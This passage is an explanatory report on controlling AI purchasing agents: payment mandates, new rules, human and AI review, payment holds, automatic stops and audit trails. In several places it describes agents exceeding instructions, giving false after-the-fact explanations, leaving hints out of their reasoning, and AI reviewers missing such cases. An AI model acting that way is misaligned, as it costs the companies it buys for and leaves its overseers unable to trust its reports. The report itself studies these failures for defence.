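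A mandate that limited only the amount might not change the supplier's position, because AP2 puts that limit in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider. If the provider approved $7,200 against a $5,000 maximum, the company's better claim would be against the provider, and its success would depend on the contract between them. The supplier could say that it hadn't seen the limit, but that would be less convincing if it processed its own payments and therefore had the Payment Mandate in its systems.

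The mandate could also help the supplier. If the company had copied the mistaken $10,000 card limit into the mandate, the supplier could use it as signed evidence that the purchase was allowed. So the company needs to check its mandates against its delegation of authority before anyone signs them.

Small overruns would test how strictly sellers apply a mandate. The roundtable discussed an agent with a £200 maximum that finds the right product for £202. AP2's rules require the payment to fail. A shop using another system might accept the order and hope nobody complains, but it would be taking a legal risk over £2 if it knew the limit.

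If the agent bought the more expensive monitors because the supplier had wrongly said that the cheaper ones were no longer available, the company could try to cancel the contract for misrepresentation, even if the signatures were valid and the agent had broken no limit. The company would need evidence of what the supplier's page showed at the time, and it might have to persuade a court that the agent's reliance on the claim counted as the company's own.

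Even if its suppliers haven't adopted AP2, the company can write to its regular ones to say that orders from the agent's account above $5,000 are valid only with a purchase order number. A supplier that has received this notice can't easily claim it didn't know about the limit. The letter reveals something about the company's budget, and it won't reach sellers that the agent finds for the first time. For those, the company still has to rely on the card's own limit.

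### New rules in the US, UK and EU

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, and it was still a bill when Luitel wrote about it in late August. The bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one that a user has authorised in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. Such agents would generally have to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user gave an agent authority.

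The bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the final charge across companies. In Luitel's shirt case, even if the agent's provider kept a better record of its own actions, the shop might not be able to link that record to the order. NIST has published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions, but its first project would cover agents working inside organisations, not those arriving from outside.

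In the UK, the Treasury has signalled that its planned reform of payments regulation will address agents. Participants in the roundtable also expected guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They thought the existing rules for payment initiation services, which start payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request, might be adaptable to agents. The FCA already allows tests with real customers and payments.

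The EU's current payment rules already apply when an agent pays, although they were written with people in mind. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. The European Commission's original proposal for the regulation kept the payer's permission as the test of whether a payment is authorised, but left open how specific that permission must be when an agent chooses the seller.

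The EU's new product liability rules will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the manager's company couldn't use them to recover the cost of unwanted monitors.

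## Human review, deliberate holds and automatic stops

An agent can order ten monitors that nobody needs while staying within every spending limit and holding a valid mandate. To catch such an order, someone has to judge whether the purchase itself makes sense. A company with busy agents makes far more purchases than its staff can review this way.

### How many purchases one person can review

Suppose the company gives purchasing agents to every department, and the agents together make 2,000 purchases a day. Software sends 5% of these to a reviewer, who needs six minutes for each. Reviewing those 100 purchases would take ten hours. In an eight-hour day she can review 80, or 4% of all purchases.

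The other 20 carry over to the next day. After a week 100 purchases are waiting, and after four weeks 400 are, so a new one waits five working days. Long before then, she will probably start spending less than six minutes on each. The company could let a purchase through if nobody has answered within a day, but then the review only delays it. If the company refuses unanswered purchases instead, its money is safer, but employees will look for ways to buy without the agent.

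Even a reviewer with enough time gets a queue, because purchases don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes six minutes, the average wait in minutes is

6 × u / (2 × (1 − u)),

where u is the share of her day that reviews take up. The wait is 3 minutes when u is 50%, 12 minutes at 80% and 57 minutes at 95%. The company would do better to send her about 64 purchases a day than 80.

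A faulty agent's purchases also tend to come in bursts. An agent that buys something every ten seconds could add 180 purchases to the queue in half an hour, which is 18 hours of review at six minutes each. Human review therefore can't be the main defence against this kind of fault.

### Which purchases to review

With room for only 4%, the choice of purchases matters a great deal, and price alone is a poor guide. The table shows what the company could lose on four purchases if each turned out to be a mistake:

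| Purchase | Price the software sees | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year software contract at $400 a month | $400 | $14,400 |
| Non-returnable $90 order that the agent repeats 50 times a week | $90 | $4,500 in the first week |
| Twenty monitors, returnable for a 15% fee | $7,200 | $1,080 |
| Ten $50 gift cards | $500 | $500 |

A $5,000 threshold would send only the monitors to the reviewer, although two of the other purchases put more money at risk.

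In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes five criteria for deciding when AI needs a person's involvement: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how quickly someone must act, how easily a check can verify the result, and whether an adversary may be interfering. Ghanem wrote them for software security, but they suit purchasing well. For example, a gift card order from an unknown website does badly on at least three of them.

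It would be natural to add novelty to the list.

 

An agent is more likely to make a mistake on its first order from a supplier, its first purchase of a particular kind or its first purchase after a model update. Agents also tend to repeat their mistakes, so reviewing these first purchases helps prevent the same mistakes in later ones.

The order in which staff review alerts also matters. *Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, describes a case from May 2018 at the London brokerage of the US bank Citigroup. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, so the firm had to buy and sell the same number at the same moment. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the alert for the purchase, split the order and bought 2 million shares with no price limit. They didn't see the alert for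 the sale until the market had closed. Their purchase had pushed up the price, and when it fell back the next morning the firm lost $2.7 million. The monitoring tool hadn't linked the two orders or ranked alerts by size, and staff had worked through them in sequence. A purchasing queue should put the largest possible losses first and show related orders as one case.

The company should also set aside perhaps ten reviews a day, or about 200 a month, for purchases chosen at random, because its rules for choosing the others will miss some problems. If all 200 passed review and errors were independent, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of purchases were bad. This assumes that the reviewer recognises bad purchases.

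### Approving without checking

The best current figures on how people respond to an agent's permission requests come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

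Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. To learn how many people were checking, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

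The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with automated review. A finance director whose budget is at stake may well be more careful. But a reviewer with 80 purchases a day passes her fiftieth in the early afternoon. If she catches 13.6% of bad purchases instead of half, the smallest purchase worth reviewing under the threshold formula rises from $4,000 to about $14,700.

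According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or turned off approval requests for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Users review plans much more carefully. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of them probably just prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch. It is still a reason to ask the manager to approve one purchasing plan a week instead of forty orders. Software can then compare each order with the plan.

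The company can estimate what share of bad requests its reviewer catches by adding known bad ones to her queue without telling her which they are. If she catches half on average, she would catch three or fewer out of twenty in only about one in 800 such tests.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Four years after the mistake with the client's shares, a trader at the same Citigroup brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares and entered an order for $444 billion. FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the sequence:

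1. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684.
2. One field should have displayed the value of the order, but its data feed was down and it used a price of −1. It displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. Other fields had the correct value, but the trader didn't check them.
3. At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that the software allowed a trader to override.
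4. Hard blocks, which traders can't override, removed $248 billion of orders. A second window then gave the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".
5. The trading system rejected another $7 billion and began selling the rest in small pieces. As it did so, other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion.
6. At 09:07 the trader noticed an unexpected position and found the error. Cancelling the order took several attempts and was complete at 09:10:30.

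By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The PRA criticised the warnings because traders could easily click through them. A shorter list would have helped, but the second window showed a single total and the trader accepted that too. The total was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. A hard limit on the total value would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup had had such a limit on its New York desk since 2013 but had not introduced it in London.

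Human monitoring didn't help either. The responsible desk had handed over to another team at 08:48 because of staff leave, and that team failed to act on 284 alerts about large orders. While European share prices fell, it telephoned other desks and read the news to find out why. A second monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an email at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

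A company could make the same mistakes with an approval screen for its agents. The screen should show the total price and quantity first, next to what the team usually buys. If the software can't calculate the total, it should block the purchase. Citigroup's software had a warning for the total value, but without market data it could only show that the figure was unavailable. The trader could override that warning like the others.

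### A second AI as reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, an AI reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that the AI missed. Using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The reviewer is a separate model that judges each risky action before the agent carries it out. As Anthropic described the original design, it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead it to a bad decision, and text planted on a web page can't reach it directly. In purchasing, such a reviewer would receive the manager's request for ten monitors and the agent's order for twenty, but not the agent's reasons for ordering twenty.

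One drawback is that the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a fact or made it up. If the agent enters a price of $306, the reviewer doesn't know whether the supplier ever quoted it. A purchasing reviewer should therefore look up prices, stock and the original requisition itself.

The original version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A purchasing reviewer could easily treat "sort out desks for the new starters" as permission to buy twenty monitors.

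If these rates applied to 2,000 purchases a day, 40 of them bad, the AI would stop about 33 bad purchases and 8 good ones, and miss about seven bad ones. A person could examine all 41 stopped purchases and still have time for a random sample of the rest. The rates come from coding, though, and an unnecessary monitor purchase is probably harder to recognise than a command that deletes a database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

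A reviewer that shares the agent's weaknesses can be much less useful than its average miss rate suggests. Let b be the chance that the agent makes a mistake in a given situation and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the two fail independently within each situation, the share of purchases that are bad and still get through is

average of (b × t) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

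The covariance is positive when the situations that confuse the agent also confuse the reviewer. Ghanem takes this model from older research on whether separately written programs fail together. An invented example shows how much it can matter:

| Kind of request | Share of purchases | Agent makes a mistake | Reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| Ambiguous | 10% | 11% | 90% |
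| Average | | 2% | 18% |

Multiplying the averages gives a prediction that 0.36% of purchases will be bad and pass review, or about 7 a day. The true figure is 1.08%, or about 22 a day, because most mistakes occur where the reviewer is weakest. Ghanem calls the true rate divided by the predicted one the coincident-failure ratio. Here it is 3, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the agent and reviewer fail independently. The company can estimate the ratio by comparing how often the reviewer misses the agent's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from another source.

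Two copies of one model are likely to have a high ratio, but buying the reviewer from another company solves only part of the problem. Ghanem points out that different developers often train on overlapping data. Both models may also rely on the same tools or the same mistaken requisition. Fixed checks, such as a comparison with the last price paid, differ more from the agent than a second language model does. Ghanem hypothesizes more broadly that AI systems that build, defend and test software fail together, but notes that nobody has yet measured this directly.

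People can make the same mistakes as an AI too. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 15% of the commands that the AI blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Reviewers who read the AI's verdict first may depend on it even more, so they should write down their own view before seeing the AI's.

Segregation of duties would require the AI reviewer to have its own login, no authority to buy, and a different owner from the buying agent. The buying agent must not be able to change the reviewer's instructions or choose what information it receives. Two copies of one model can meet all these conditions and still accept the same misleading product description, so the company also needs to measure how often they fail together. A person still has to decide what the purchases are for, since both models could faithfully carry out a bad policy.

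### Deciding now and committing later

An agent's decision and the company's commitment don't have to happen at the same moment. A hold is a deliberate wait between the decision and the point at which nobody can undo it, and there are several ways to create one:

| Hold | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed dispatch | Software keeps the order for an hour before sending it | The price or stock may change |
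| Batch payment | The company pays its invoices together, once a day or week | It may already owe the money |
| Escrow | A third party keeps the payment until the buyer confirms delivery | The seller has to agree, and there may be a fee |
| Cancellation period | The agent orders at once, and the company can cancel until a deadline | Someone has to notice in time |

A purchase that needs approval waits until somebody approves it, whereas a held purchase goes ahead when the hold ends unless a person or software objects. Holds therefore take no reviewer time on good purchases, but they achieve nothing if the purchases go unchecked. Software can do much of the checking. For instance, it can easily spot four orders for five monitors in a one-hour batch.

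If the company can cancel everything it is holding, its exposure becomes

spending per hour × (detection delay − length of the hold),

or zero if the hold is longer than the detection delay. Suppose a faulty agent spends $10,000 an hour and someone notices after three hours. With a one-hour hold, $20,000 of purchases have become final, and with a four-hour hold none have. The company should still reserve the money when the agent decides to buy.

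### How the UK put delay back into bank payments

UK bank transfers often arrive within seconds, which helps criminals who trick people into sending them money. Since 30 October 2024, an amendment to *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* has let banks delay suspicious payments. The money must normally reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day, but the payer's bank may now wait until the end of the fourth if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and must normally tell the payer by then about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do.

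The bank may use the time only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) adds that the bank must pay as soon as it has settled the question, even if that happens on the first day. Suspicion must have an objective basis in fact. An unusual payment is a reason to look further, but it isn't necessarily suspicious, since ordinary customers make them too. A company could treat its agents' unusual purchases the same way when deciding which to hold.

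The rule gives the manager's company little protection. It doesn't cover ordinary card payments, which the seller initiates, or an agent's honest mistake. It might cover a bank transfer to a criminal who deceived the agent. Larger businesses can also agree with their bank that the rule won't apply to them.

It is hard to say whether banks' power to delay payments works. Rachel Blake, a Treasury minister, told Parliament in June 2026 that the Treasury doesn't collect data on how often banks use it. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) covered the rules on reimbursing victims and the published data on banks' performance, but not the delays.

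The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, has proposed a simpler hold in *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026). Transfers of more than ₹10,000 (roughly $100) would wait for an hour, during which the payer could cancel for any reason. Such transfers make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so the threshold would keep smaller payments instant while still covering nearly all the losses. Payments to merchants would be exempt.

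Payers could also put trusted recipients on a list that skips the wait. RBI acknowledges that fraudsters may persuade victims to use this list. Someone could similarly persuade an agent to list a dishonest supplier, so only a person should be able to add suppliers to the list.

According to RBI, banks in Singapore impose at least 12 hours of restrictions after changes such as a login from a new device or a first transfer to a new recipient. A similar rule for purchasing agents could hold the first order with each new supplier and let repeat orders through.

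### What a hold costs

The price may rise while an order is on hold. Suppose 2% of purchases are bad and a hold lets the company catch half of those. On a $900 flight, a hold then saves an average of $9. If there is a 20% chance that the fare rises by 10% during the wait, the hold costs an average of $18, so it isn't worthwhile. On $4,000 of office chairs with a 5% chance of a 10% rise, a hold saves an average of $40 and costs $20. Where a seller allows free cancellation, the agent can secure the price at once and the company can review the order afterwards at no cost.

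Late payment can also lead to charges and lost opportunities. The FCA explains that under the UK rule, the bank must cover interest and charges directly caused by the delay, but not profit the customer missed. A company that delays its own agent's purchase bears both losses itself.

Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for high-risk or high-value payments, but they warn that the delay can increase liquidity risk, the risk of not having cash when it is needed. When software plans a company's payments together, one late payment can disrupt the others. If a customer's $50,000 arrives on Thursday instead of Tuesday, the recipient may have to borrow to pay its staff on Wednesday. The delay can also weaken a hedge, a trade meant to offset a risk such as a change in exchange rates, because the hedge and the payment no longer happen together. These effects are negligible for a purchase of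 a few monitors but could matter to a company with little spare cash.

### When software should stop the agent

An automatic stop halts an agent's spending when a set condition is met, without waiting for a person, whereas a rate limit lets a faulty agent keep spending slowly. Claude Code has a simple stop based on refusals. According to Anthropic, the software calls for a person after its reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the session if nobody is available.

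A purchasing agent's mistakes may pass every check, so it needs other triggers, such as sudden growth in spending, many similar orders, prices well above the last ones paid, and missing budget or price data.

Switching everything off at the first sign of trouble would be expensive. Davidovic and Tourpe favour graduated responses that contain a problem where it occurs, with clear authority over who may use them. The company could start with something like this:

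| Trigger | Response | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Three refused purchases in a row | The agent may only propose purchases | The manager |
| Spending in an hour at four times the usual peak | Hold all of the agent's unsent orders | The manager, after checking them |
| Missing budget or price data | No new purchases | Software, once the data return and pass a check |
| The same fault in two agents | Suspend every agent that uses the same model | The finance director |

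Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a badly designed stop could create a single point of failure or let an attacker shut down payments by triggering it. For instance, a dishonest supplier might flood an agent with faulty price data to stop it from buying from rival suppliers. Faulty data from one supplier should therefore suspend purchases from that supplier only.

Most alarms will probably be false, because serious faults are rare. Suppose an agent malfunctions on one day in 500, and the automatic stop catches 95% of malfunctions but also triggers on 1% of normal days. Over 500 days it will trigger about six times, and about five of those will be false alarms. If each false alarm costs $500 in delays and staff time, the total is about $2,500, a small price for preventing a $75,000 loss. The greater danger is that people get used to false alarms and restart the agent without checking for a fault,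 or loosen the trigger until it misses real malfunctions.

Citigroup loosened an automatic stop that suspended trading in a share if its price had moved by a set percentage since the trader placed the order. In March 2020, during the pandemic's market volatility, staff raised the percentage from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the error of May 2022. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%. Citigroup restored the old setting four days later. Any temporary change to a trigger should expire automatically, so that keeping it requires a new decision.

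### Orders in progress, restarts and tests

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel what it has already ordered. The company's software should first block new purchases by the agent and any other agents it has started, then deal with existing orders. It can delete unsent orders and release the money reserved for them. If an order is already with a supplier, the software can send a cancellation, but it should keep the money reserved until the supplier confirms.

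Some half-finished purchases are better completed. If the agent has booked flights for a team but not the hotel, a person may need to book the hotel by hand while the agent is suspended.

Cancelling takes time even when people know what is wrong. The Citigroup trader needed three and a half minutes to cancel after noticing the problem. At $30,000 a minute, the manager's agent could spend another $105,000 in that time, so a single control should block all its new purchases before anyone starts cancelling old ones. Knight Capital's losses grew while its technicians looked for the cause with the system still running.

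Many people should be able to stop an agent, but only a few should be able to restart it. The agent must not be able to restart itself, either directly or by opening a new session. Ghanem would leave the last-resort power to halt a system with people, because a fault or an attacker may have compromised all of its automatic checks. Whoever restarts the agent should first record what triggered the stop and what has changed since. If nobody has found the cause, the agent can return with a $500 limit or with permission only to propose purchases.

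The company also has to test the whole route from trigger to supplier. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, and the PRA concluded that following trades across several systems could have exposed gaps between them. For purchasing, the company could let a simulated faulty agent place orders with a test supplier and measure how much it spends before its orders stop. They have to stop within two and a half minutes to keep the loss below $75,000. At least one test should be on a public holiday, when the people who normally respond are away, as they were at Citigroup.

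## Audit trails for purchases no person made

Before restarting a stopped agent, a company has to find out what the agent bought and why. The company needs the same information to dispute a charge or decide whether to raise the agent's spending limit. This information comes from the audit trail, the records that show who authorised a purchase, why, and what happened next. Ordinary audit trails leave out a lot, and auditors have long filled the gaps by asking the people involved.

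### What the paperwork for twenty monitors proves

The company still has the paperwork for the twenty monitors that the manager bought by hand, from her requisition to the payment. It shows that someone using the finance director's login approved $7,200 on a particular day, and that the company paid for what it received. It doesn't show whether the director read the requisition, or why a team of six needed twenty monitors.

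The main US rules on how auditors deal with such gaps are in *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing public companies' controls over financial reporting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those companies' auditors, issued the standard. Under it, an auditor often does a walkthrough by following one transaction from its start until it reaches the accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks the staff what they think the procedure requires.

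The PCAOB doesn't let auditors conclude that a control works just by asking staff about it. It ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually provide, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again.

Auditors also test samples. If 5% of purchases are bad, a random sample of 60 includes at least one of them more than 95% of the time, so the auditor will almost certainly notice a careless buyer. A short burst of mistakes is much harder to find. A company whose agents make 2,000 purchases a day makes about 500,000 in a working year. If one agent makes 180 bad purchases in half an hour and the rest are fine, a sample of 60 will miss all of them 98% of the time.

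### What the log leaves out when an agent buys

If the agent uses the manager's login, the log may show that she ordered ten monitors at 10:04, when she was in a meeting. If an auditor asks why she chose that supplier, she can't say, because she first heard of the supplier when the monitors arrived.

Purchases are harder to trace when agents pass work to other agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording which agent asked, what it asked for, the authorisation it used, the time and the outcome. Its sample log entry also names the agent that did the work and the task that led to it, so a reader can follow the chain back to the person who started it.

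The agent may also have changed since the purchase. An auditor can ask the manager in October about something she bought in March, but by then the agent's developer may have replaced the model or someone may have edited its instructions, so an auditor who questions the agent could be questioning different software. The supplier's web page may show different prices too.

### Asking the agent why

The agent will probably still give a fluent answer. The agent that bought 72 eggs gave one, and it was false. When someone asks about an old purchase, an agent usually reads whatever records it has and writes a new explanation that fits them. That explanation may have little to do with how the agent made the choice.

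The reasoning that an agent writes before it buys is better evidence, but it can leave out what influenced the purchase. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old and exam questions aren't purchases, so the rates for current agents could be quite different. Still, a "bestseller" label could easily sway an agent without appearing in its reasoning.

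The reasoning is worth keeping anyway, because it can be incriminating. If an agent writes that it will invent a lower price to quote to a supplier, that is strong evidence of deception, while an innocent explanation is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. The same is true of people, who also misreport their reasons, so it would make sense to treat an agent's explanation the way the PCAOB treats answers from a company's staff.

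An auditor can also test the agent's explanation by replaying the decision, as Andon Labs did with its radio station. Suppose the auditor suspects that the words "only two left at this price" led the agent to choose a more expensive supplier. The auditor restores the information the agent had, then runs the agent 25 times with those words and 25 times without. If it picks the expensive supplier 22 times with the words and three times without, the words very probably influenced the original choice, whatever reason the agent gave.

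An auditor can replay an agent's purchasing decision only if the company saved the inputs and can still run the same version of the model. If that version is no longer available, the replay tests only the newer one. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records of agents' runs that people can replay.

### A sufficient record for one purchase

Proposals for agents' logs agree on most of what to record. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) proposes a single chain linking the user's request, the data retrieved, the reasoning, the tools used, the checks, any human approval and the final action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the plans the agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. Neither is specifically about purchasing, where the record also has to track the payment and the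 goods.

Suppose that on Monday 16 November 2026 the manager's agent orders ten monitors at $360 each, plus $200 for tax and delivery, for a total of $3,800. A sufficient record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | The company, through the support manager |
| Agent | Purchasing agent 7, using its own login; the manager is its owner |
| Model and instructions | Model version 5.1 and instructions version 17, both in use since 2 November |
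| Mandate | Ten monitors from approved suppliers by 20 November, for at most $4,000; the manager signed it at 10:03 |
| Her instruction | "Ten monitors for the new starters by Friday, please. No more than $4,000." |
| Data seen | Stock system at 10:03: no spare monitors; saved copies of three suppliers' pages |
| Alternatives | Supplier A: $3,800, arrives Thursday; B: $3,640, arrives in three weeks; C: $4,150, arrives Wednesday |
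| Agent's stated reason | A is the cheapest that meets the deadline |
| Rule results | Approved supplier: pass; $5,000 per-purchase limit: pass; 30-day total for this purpose, $3,800: pass; monthly budget, $61,500 left: pass |
| Reservation | $4,000 at 10:04:07, under requisition 8816 |
| Approval | None required under version 9 of the rules |
| Payment | Supplier A charged $3,800 on 18 November; the software released the other $200 |
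| Delivery | A warehouse clerk counted ten monitors on 19 November |

Suppose somebody then finds ten unused monitors in a cupboard. The ordinary paperwork would look the same whether the stock system had reported ten monitors or none, but the record shows that it reported none. The company should therefore correct the stock data and check other orders that relied on it. If the system had reported ten, that would mean the agent had ignored the figure, and the company should lower the agent's spending limit while it investigates.

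The agent should write as little of the audit trail as possible. It has to supply its reason and its list of alternatives, but the other entries can come from systems it can't edit. An auditor should check the list against the saved pages, because the agent could leave out a cheaper offer it saw.

The timing of each entry also matters. The design in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) makes one entry before an action and another after it or after an error, although this slows the system somewhat. If the agent crashes halfway through a payment, the first entry will show that it had tried to pay. Refused orders need records too. The AI AGENT Act, still a bill when last reported, would generally require real-time records from the agents it covers, but a company has enough reason to keep them even without the law.

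### Making tampering visible

A dishonest employee, or an attacker who controls the agent, may want to alter the record afterwards. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that organisations are exploring append-only logs, which let software add entries but not change old ones. A common way to reveal changes is to chain the entries together. If eᵢ is the text of entry i and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, each entry's fingerprint is

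hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

If someone changes $3,800 to $2,800, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do any of the later ones.

Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute every later fingerprint. The company can prevent this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this. If the company sends a fingerprint once an hour, an insider can still rewrite up to an hour of purchases, or up to 360 purchases for an agent that buys every ten seconds.

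*Agent Flight Recorder* cites an older technique, from a 1997 report by Bellare and Yee, that protects log entries made before a break-in. The logging system keeps replacing its secret key and destroying the old one, so an intruder who steals the current key can't use it to forge earlier entries.

These methods can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, or reveal a purchase that was never logged. To check for these problems, the company should compare the log with its card and bank statements every day. A charge with no matching record may mean the agent has found another way to pay.

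### Privacy and storage

A complete record can contain new employees' home addresses, suppliers' confidential quotes and any emails the manager forwarded. EU data protection law sometimes gives people the right to have their personal data erased, but deleting an entry would break the chain. The company can avoid this conflict by keeping personal details in a separate file and putting only a fingerprint of that file in the log.

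A fingerprint of a home address isn't anonymous, because someone could compute the fingerprints of likely addresses until one matched. The software should add a long random number to the address before fingerprinting it, and later delete the number together with the address. The company should also restrict who can open the full record, since the finance director, for example, usually needs only the rule results and the amounts.

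Audit records are cheap to store. If each record takes up 5 megabytes, mostly for saved web pages, 500,000 purchases a year need 2.5 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, that costs about $50 a month. The company should keep each record at least until it can no longer return the goods or dispute the charge. For a three-year software contract, that means more than three years.

### Records held by three companies

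When an AI agent makes a purchase, the supplier, the payment company and the buyer each hold only part of the record. A shared reference, such as the requisition number, lets an investigator match the three parts.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the job of keeping records coherent across agents and organisations to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. That would probably be the manager's company or its software provider. Neither can force a supplier to preserve an old web page, so the agent should save its own copy.

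A supplier may reply that the buyer could have altered its copy. Signed baskets help where suppliers support them. *NovaFabric* also cites a proposal for receipts that the receiving party attests, which would give the buyer evidence that doesn't come only from its own systems.

The buyer's auditor has a similar problem. A fairly new US rule covers the reliability of electronic information that a company gets from outside and passes to its auditor. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2025), an industry group for public company auditors, the rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so the 2026 audit is the first affected for companies that use the calendar year. The PCAOB has described circumstances in which it won't fault an auditor for skipping separate tests of such information. The rule could apply to an invoice that the agent downloaded and saved,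 and the auditor may prefer to get payment data directly from the bank.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO, a committee of five US accounting and auditing bodies, publishes the framework that companies most often use for controls over financial reporting. On 23 February 2026 it released *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, which applies the framework to AI that produces text, makes judgements or acts through other software. The guidance is voluntary, and Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies not to treat it as a rulebook.

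COSO starts from the fact that a model can be confidently wrong, so companies should treat its output as a claim that needs evidence. Three of its recommendations bear directly on the manager's agent:

- Each AI tool should have a named owner with the authority to change it and responsibility for the results.
- Prompts, thresholds and data sources should have a version history, and nobody should change them without documented approval and a way to go back.
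- Whoever configures the AI should not also approve or review its output.

The second recommendation covers changes that companies could easily overlook. Most would require approval to raise an agent's limit from $5,000 to $10,000, but they might treat changing its instructions from "use approved suppliers" to "prefer approved suppliers" as a simple wording edit, even though it could affect more money. In one of COSO's examples, an AI system posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence exceeds a set threshold. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the results.

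The third would stop the manager from telling her agent to favour a friend's company and then approving the orders herself. A company too small to separate these jobs could have someone outside the team check a sample.

COSO also distinguishes between relying and not relying on AI output as evidence that a control works. Suppose an AI system matches invoices to orders. If a manager approves the payments after looking only at the AI's results, the company relies on the AI. If an employee repeats the matching for all the invoices or a sample of them, and documents the review, it doesn't. A company that relies on the AI should keep:

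- the prompt, settings and model version
- the reasons for choosing any sample, and how staff resolved exceptions
- enough evidence to show that the control was well designed and worked

By this definition, a human name in the approval field doesn't prove that a person made the purchase. A finance director who approves the monitors from an AI-written summary, without opening the requisition, is relying on the AI.

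COSO's guidance collects professional advice and doesn't test whether companies that follow it lose less money. Some of the checks it recommends may be too slow for purchasing. In one of its cases, a team discovers through quarterly monitoring that software reads scanned contracts less accurately after a supplier's update, and reverses the update within 24 hours. An agent could place thousands of orders before the next quarterly check. COSO also suggests comparing the output of independent models, which is less reassuring if different models tend to make the same mistakes.

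### What US audit rules require

US public companies have had to keep internal accounting controls since the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires most of them to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019). Under the PCAOB's standard, those controls should give reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its managers and directors have authorised. They should also prevent, or detect in time, unauthorised purchases that could materially affect the accounts.

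This doesn't require a person to approve every order. It also leaves out most small mistakes, since $7,200 of unwanted monitors won't mislead a large company's investors. But auditors judge a weakness by what could reasonably go wrong, not only by what has. So an agent with no limit on its total spending could be a serious weakness even if it had never wasted money.

The auditor has to test a spending limit directly, because a year without bad purchases doesn't prove that the limit works. For instance, the auditor can have the agent submit a $6,000 order that is over the limit and check that the software refuses it.

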